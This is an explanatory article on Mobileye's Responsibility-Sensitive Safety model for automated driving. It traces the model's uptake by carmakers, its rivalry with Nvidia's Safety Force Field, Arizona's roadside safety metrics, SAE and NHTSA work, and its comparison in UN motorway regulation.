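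They had a stronger argument about false alarms. Emergency braking is violent, so manufacturers set it to ignore doubtful detections, which means it misses some real hazards. Gentle braking does less harm when triggered by mistake, so manufacturers could make it more sensitive and use it at higher speeds.

The first version would need only the forward-facing camera, or camera and radar, that emergency braking already uses. The full version, which would also handle cut-ins and junctions, would need cameras all round the car and a map built from data that other cars collect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that the full version would cost five to ten times as much as emergency braking. Mobileye sells both the camera software and the map, so it would have been an obvious supplier for carmakers adopting the full version.

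### Buying RSS inside a Mobileye system

Intel's examples of progress with RSS included a ride-hailing service in Israel planned by Mobileye, Volkswagen and Volkswagen's Israeli importer, Champion Motors. Intel also listed a project with Beijing's public transport company. Both fleets would "leverage the RSS model for safety".

Volkswagen's support differed from Baidu's. Under the Israeli plan, Volkswagen was to provide electric cars, Champion Motors was to run the fleet, and Mobileye was to supply the self-driving system, which included RSS. A carmaker can buy such a system for its performance or price without having a view on whether competitors should follow the same rules. To adopt RSS as a standard, Volkswagen would also have had to apply it to cars with other suppliers' systems or require it from those suppliers, and the announcement did not commit it to either.

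The partners missed their 2022 target for full commercial operation. Volkswagen continued to work with Mobileye on automated driving and later chose its system for a self-driving version of the ID. Buzz electric van. That choice is a good sign for Mobileye's business, but we can learn little from it about RSS as a common rule.

### Nvidia's rival model

In March 2019, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a safety model of its own, Safety Force Field. It assigns each road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop, and calculates the space the road user would pass through while carrying it out. If two of these spaces overlap at the same time, both road users are in danger, and each must act at least as safely as its procedure requires.

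In the editorial *Innovation Requires Originality*, which Mobileye still lists with its RSS material, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argued that Nvidia's Safety Force Field was a close but inferior copy of RSS that gave the same concepts new names. Nvidia presented Safety Force Field as a new model and said that it rests on the single principle of avoiding collisions, while other models need a long list of rules. Nvidia also stressed that its model considers braking and steering together.

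Both companies had a point. The two models share a central idea, that a car must always keep enough room for a safe manoeuvre and begin that manoeuvre before the room runs out. But RSS uses separate formulas for lengthwise and sideways movement, and a model that combines them can differ in what it allows, for instance when a car is too close to an obstacle to brake in time but could steer around it.

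The quarrel was awkward for Mobileye's campaign. Nvidia independently reaching nearly the same rules would have been a good argument for making them standard. By treating the similarity as imitation, Mobileye reminded other companies that it regarded the model as its own. According to Mobileye, Nvidia still joined the IEEE working group that Weast chaired, so the dispute did not end cooperation on a neutral text.

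### Mobileye's position in 2026

Mobileye's recent safety certificate covers its development process rather than a driving rule. According to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026), the German testing company TÜV SÜD confirmed on 22 October that Mobileye develops its automatic emergency braking in line with ISO 21448. This standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a camera cannot see well enough or a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way.

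The auditors looked at how Mobileye identifies and reduces such risks. Gasgoo does not mention RSS, and a competitor with different braking rules could earn the same certificate. The certificate is useful evidence of careful engineering, but it neither supports nor weakens the case for RSS as a shared standard. It also covers emergency braking, the technology that preventive braking was supposed to improve on.

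Mobileye's robotaxi plans matter more to that case. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reported in June that the company would start a service in one American city, after 25 years of selling its technology to carmakers without competing with them. It will now compete with some of those customers.

The formulas will be as neutral as before, but these rivals will have more reason than carmakers did in 2019 to insist that someone else set the parameters. The service could also help RSS if Mobileye published how often its cars reached an unsafe distance and what happened next. Other companies could then judge the model by its results in traffic, which neither the white paper nor the Israeli project provided.

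## Arizona, US federal regulators and UN vehicle rules

Only a public authority could set the RSS parameters for every vehicle on the road, and Arizona gave Intel its best chance of influencing one. On 11 October 2018, the state announced a public-private research body, later called the Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM). Intel (2018) listed seven founding partners: itself, three state agencies and three state universities. Each had a seat on the board and a say in research priorities, and Intel would offer RSS to the others as a "starting point". The partners planned:

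- research on regulation and liability, including how to compensate people after a crash
- standards and best practices for the industry
- an enclosed 2.1-mile (3.4 km) test track
- a traffic incident centre to connect police and emergency crews with automated vehicles

These plans were more specific than anything in the Valeo agreement, but there is no public sign that the track opened. The Institute of Automated Mobility's *Operational Safety Assessment Metrics for ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, an undated account of its work on measuring safe driving, describes tests at road intersections and mentions neither the track nor the incident centre. The measurement project, which began in August 2019, is the institute's clearest result and the part of its work most closely tied to RSS.

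### Measuring RSS distances from the roadside

Wishart, Como and colleagues, including Intel's Weast, proposed the first set of measures in *Driving Safety Performance Assessment Metrics for ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2020). They used the RSS formulas for lengthwise and sideways distance to judge a vehicle from outside, whereas Mobileye had designed RSS to run inside the car.

The institute tested the idea at an intersection in Anthem, Arizona. According to AZTrans' *The Development of a Cooperative Safety Performance Assessment Framework* (2019), a project page from a transport centre at Northern Arizona University, the site had cameras, radar, lidar and a feed from the traffic signals. Software detects each vehicle, places it on a map and works out its speed from successive positions. It then calculates the RSS minimum distance and compares it with the actual gap:

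$$\text{safety ratio} = \frac{\text{actual distance}}{\text{RSS minimum distance}}$$

When two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, RSS requires a gap of 33 m between them, given the braking values used earlier and a reaction time of 1 second. If the cameras show a gap of 20 m, the ratio of actual to required distance is 0.6. If the sideways distance is also too short, the software checks whether the car's acceleration stays within the limits of a proper response.

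A manufacturer does not have to share any data for this, and analysts can use the same sensors to assess human drivers. But cameras cannot measure a driver's reaction time or the state of the brakes, so the analyst still has to assume the RSS parameters. A small measurement error can also make a driver who was keeping a safe distance appear to break the rule. If the software overestimates the rear car's speed by 1 m/s, the required gap in the example rises from 33 m to 37 m.

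*Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (2022), which reviews the institute's measures, warns that a higher ratio does not necessarily mean more safety. Under RSS, a car at twice the minimum distance is no safer than one just above it, since the rules guarantee that neither will hit the car in front.

Wishart and colleagues took only some of their measures from RSS. They also included older ones from traffic engineering, such as time to collision, along with traffic violations and abrupt driving. The limit for abrupt braking was 0.61 g, or about 6 m/s², just above the 5.8 m/s² that RSS requires in the earlier examples. A car that brakes slightly harder than its proper response requires could therefore satisfy the RSS measure but exceed the limit for abrupt braking.

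### What the tests covered

Elli, Wishart and colleagues first tried the measures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator (*Evaluation of Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) Metrics for Automated Vehicles in Simulation*, 2021). Jammula, Wishart and Yang then calculated the safe-distance measures from video of cars following one another in real traffic (*Evaluation of Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) Metrics for Automated Vehicles Using Real-World Data*, 2022).

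The most comprehensive study is Como's Arizona State University doctoral dissertation, *Operational Safety Assessment Methodology Framework* (2022). Como simulated car-following, left turns and cut-ins, including some that ended in a collision, and scored how serious each violation was. He also used drone footage to analyse four car-following runs on a public road in Anthem, and compared the tracking software's results with reference measurements.

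Como had no automated driving system to test, so he concentrated on measures that need no access to a car's software. He left validation to later work because it would require far more data. Four runs can show that the calculation works on a real road, but not whether cars with poor scores crash more often. Exponent (2021), the engineering consultancy that led the project, had said the data would help establish the link between scores and collisions.

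Exponent also reported that the institute was expanding from Anthem to several sites. The last phase the institute describes ended in April 2023, and it is unclear whether the institute is still active.

### The SAE document

The measures did reach SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry. Jeffrey Wishart, who led the project, also chaired an SAE task force on testing automated vehicles. In 2022, the institute began aligning its measures with J3237, a document the task force was drafting.

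SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (J3237) is a voluntary Recommended Practice issued on 20 August 2025. It defines ways to measure how well an automated system drives and explains the uses of each and the alternatives to it. The public summary does not name RSS. The draft that Como described had a general category for safe-distance measures, which could include the RSS formulas alongside competing ones.

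J3237 leaves out two things that Mobileye wanted in a standard. It does not specify how a vehicle should act, so it contains no duty to make a proper response. It also sets no values for reaction time, braking or any other assumption, so users must choose their own until regulators, industry practice or research supply them. Seven years after Arizona offered a public venue for RSS, it was still undecided who would set the parameters.

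That is reasonable for a document about measurement, but two companies can get different results for the same driving, as they can with Intel's software library.

### RSS and the US road-safety regulator

At the federal level, Mobileye and Intel tried to show that RSS fitted material that regulators already used. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, has a list of 37 pre-crash scenarios, which government researchers drew up by sorting the crashes in a national database into types. Mobileye worked through how a car that follows RSS would respond to scenarios on the list, and Intel used the list in an infographic for the Arizona announcement.

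This was a sensible way to explain RSS to a regulator. It tested whether the rules specified a response to common kinds of crash, which is a broader question than whether the following-distance formula works. It could not show that a real car would recognise the scenario in time. The list also comes from crashes between human drivers, so it may miss mistakes that only an automated car would make. Because the list was public, Mobileye could use it without NHTSA's agreement.

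NHTSA discussed RSS in December 2020, when it asked for public comment on a possible safety framework for automated driving. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) divides the driving task into sensing, perception, planning and control, and surveys ways to measure each. RSS appears in a section on "other notable efforts", together with Nvidia's Safety Force Field and the white paper by Intel and ten other companies. NHTSA summarised the model in a few sentences and cited Mobileye's claim that the model also covers special cases such as unmarked roads and collisions with pedestrians.

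The same section describes a 2018 report by RAND, a US research organisation, on how to define, measure and communicate the safety of automated vehicles. Intel had counted that report as progress for RSS because RAND's researchers cited the model, but the researchers did not become partners in promoting it.

NHTSA was also developing its own measure, which calculates whether a crash would follow if a car made the best manoeuvre available to it over a short period while other road users made the worst. It requires less judgement than RSS about how other drivers can reasonably be expected to behave, but more computation, which the agency was trying to reduce.

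In its 2020 request, NHTSA did not propose making RSS or any similar formula compulsory. It thought any federal standard on automated driving might be too early, and warned that a premature one could focus on the wrong measure and give a false sense of security. It expected that regulation would probably become necessary eventually. Mobileye wanted regulators to set the numbers early, but NHTSA offered little more than polite interest.

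### The UN rule for motorway driving

RSS came closer to becoming binding law at the United Nations, whose vehicle rules apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while a human remains available to take over. The first version, adopted before 2022, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Regulators then worked on an amendment to raise the limit to 130 km/h, and RSS was one of two new models proposed for it.

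The other was the Fuzzy Safety Model, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its inventors compared both with the two models already in the regulation. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, wanted a model that could separate dangerous situations in which an automated car must avoid a crash from those in which nobody could fairly expect it to.

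RSS was not designed for this purpose. It specifies how a car should drive, and Mattas and colleagues warned that such rules can stop manufacturers from finding better solutions. They got around this by simulating a driver who obeys RSS and recording which crashes that driver avoids. A manufacturer could then use any software, as long as its car did at least as well.

#### How the four models work

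The simplest model is a formula for a slower car cutting in. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, is greater than

$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed in m/s. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and 0.35 seconds allows for perception and for the brakes to build up. If the automated car is 50 km/h faster, the limit is about 1.5 seconds.

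The regulation's second model imitates a competent and careful human driver, who notices that another car is leaving its lane, takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Both of the regulation's models respond to emergencies. RSS and the fuzzy model can act earlier because they compare the gap with the distances the two cars need to stop.

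RSS classes a situation as either safe or dangerous, and requires firm braking as soon as it becomes dangerous. The fuzzy model has an intermediate zone in which braking increases with the danger. With the study's settings and both cars travelling at 110 km/h, RSS requires nothing of the rear car until the gap falls below 36 m, when it must brake at 6 m/s². The fuzzy model begins to brake very lightly at 116 m and reaches 3 m/s², a comfortable rate, at 36 m.

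#### What the comparison found

In simulated cut-ins, RSS and the fuzzy model avoided crashes that the regulation's two models did not, mainly when the other car started well ahead and changed lanes slowly. RSS avoided a few more crashes than the fuzzy model because it brakes harder.

RSS also caused crashes that would not have happened if the automated car had kept its speed. In these cases, the other car was only slightly ahead, much slower and drifting across gradually. The automated car would have passed before their paths met, but braking put it in the other car's way. This result may be partly due to how Mattas and colleagues simulated RSS. They made the car brake if the sideways distance was the last to become unsafe and the car could not restore it by stopping its own drift. The basic rule requires only the sideways response in that case. Without the extra braking, though, RSS would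 probably have prevented fewer crashes in other cut-ins.

In another test, the car in front braked sharply. RSS had a few crashes at very high speed, while the careful-driver and fuzzy models had none. However, the maximum braking assumed for the front car was 6 m/s² in RSS and 7 m/s² in the fuzzy model. Raising the RSS value to 7 m/s² would lengthen its safe distance at 110 km/h from 36 m to 47 m. Mattas and colleagues accepted that more cautious values would have prevented the crashes.

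They then used drone recordings of real traffic on German motorways near Cologne. They picked out 99 severe cut-ins, none of which had led to a crash, and checked whether each model would also have avoided one. To look for needless braking, they ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes.

| Model | Crashes in 99 cut-ins that humans avoided | Pairs with needless braking |
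|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision formula | 14 | 0 |
| Careful human driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

RSS matched the human drivers in every cut-in and braked needlessly in 0.3% of pairs, compared with 6.5% for the fuzzy model. Mattas and colleagues still preferred the fuzzy model because its braking was usually gentle and closer to how people brake, whereas RSS braked hard and might surprise drivers behind. In one case, RSS cut the car's speed by 25 m/s (90 km/h).

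Their concern about hard braking is fair, and Mobileye had already addressed it by proposing gradual preventive braking for ordinary cars. But the fuzzy model's inventors ran the comparison, chose the settings and decided how to weigh gentle braking against hard braking. The recordings also contained no crashes, so they could not show how any of the models performs when human drivers fail. The figures support keeping RSS as a serious candidate at least as well as they support rejecting it.

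The regulators chose the fuzzy model for the amendment, alongside the careful human driver model. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the regulation's settings, which put comfortable braking at 4 m/s² instead of the study's 3 m/s². This change means light braking in the 110 km/h example starts at 77 m instead of 116 m, which should reduce needless interventions. Mobileye can still use RSS in a system to meet the regulation, but its competitors are not required to use it.

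### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also show that they manage safety properly throughout the company. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

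The forum adopted a parallel global technical regulation at the same session. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, followed by monitoring of vehicles in use. The published summaries of the two regulations do not mention RSS or a formula for safe distance. Like the ISO specification, the regulations appear to leave the choice of driving rules to each company. A company could include RSS in its safety case, and an authority could accept that argument without expecting other companies to make it.

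According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the United States helped develop the regulation with China, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan. The regulation will not bind American manufacturers unless NHTSA turns it into a federal rule. China is already preparing compulsory national standards with more detailed technical requirements. RSS may have a better chance of being included in those standards than in the UN text, because a Chinese industry alliance has had an RSS-based standard since 2019.
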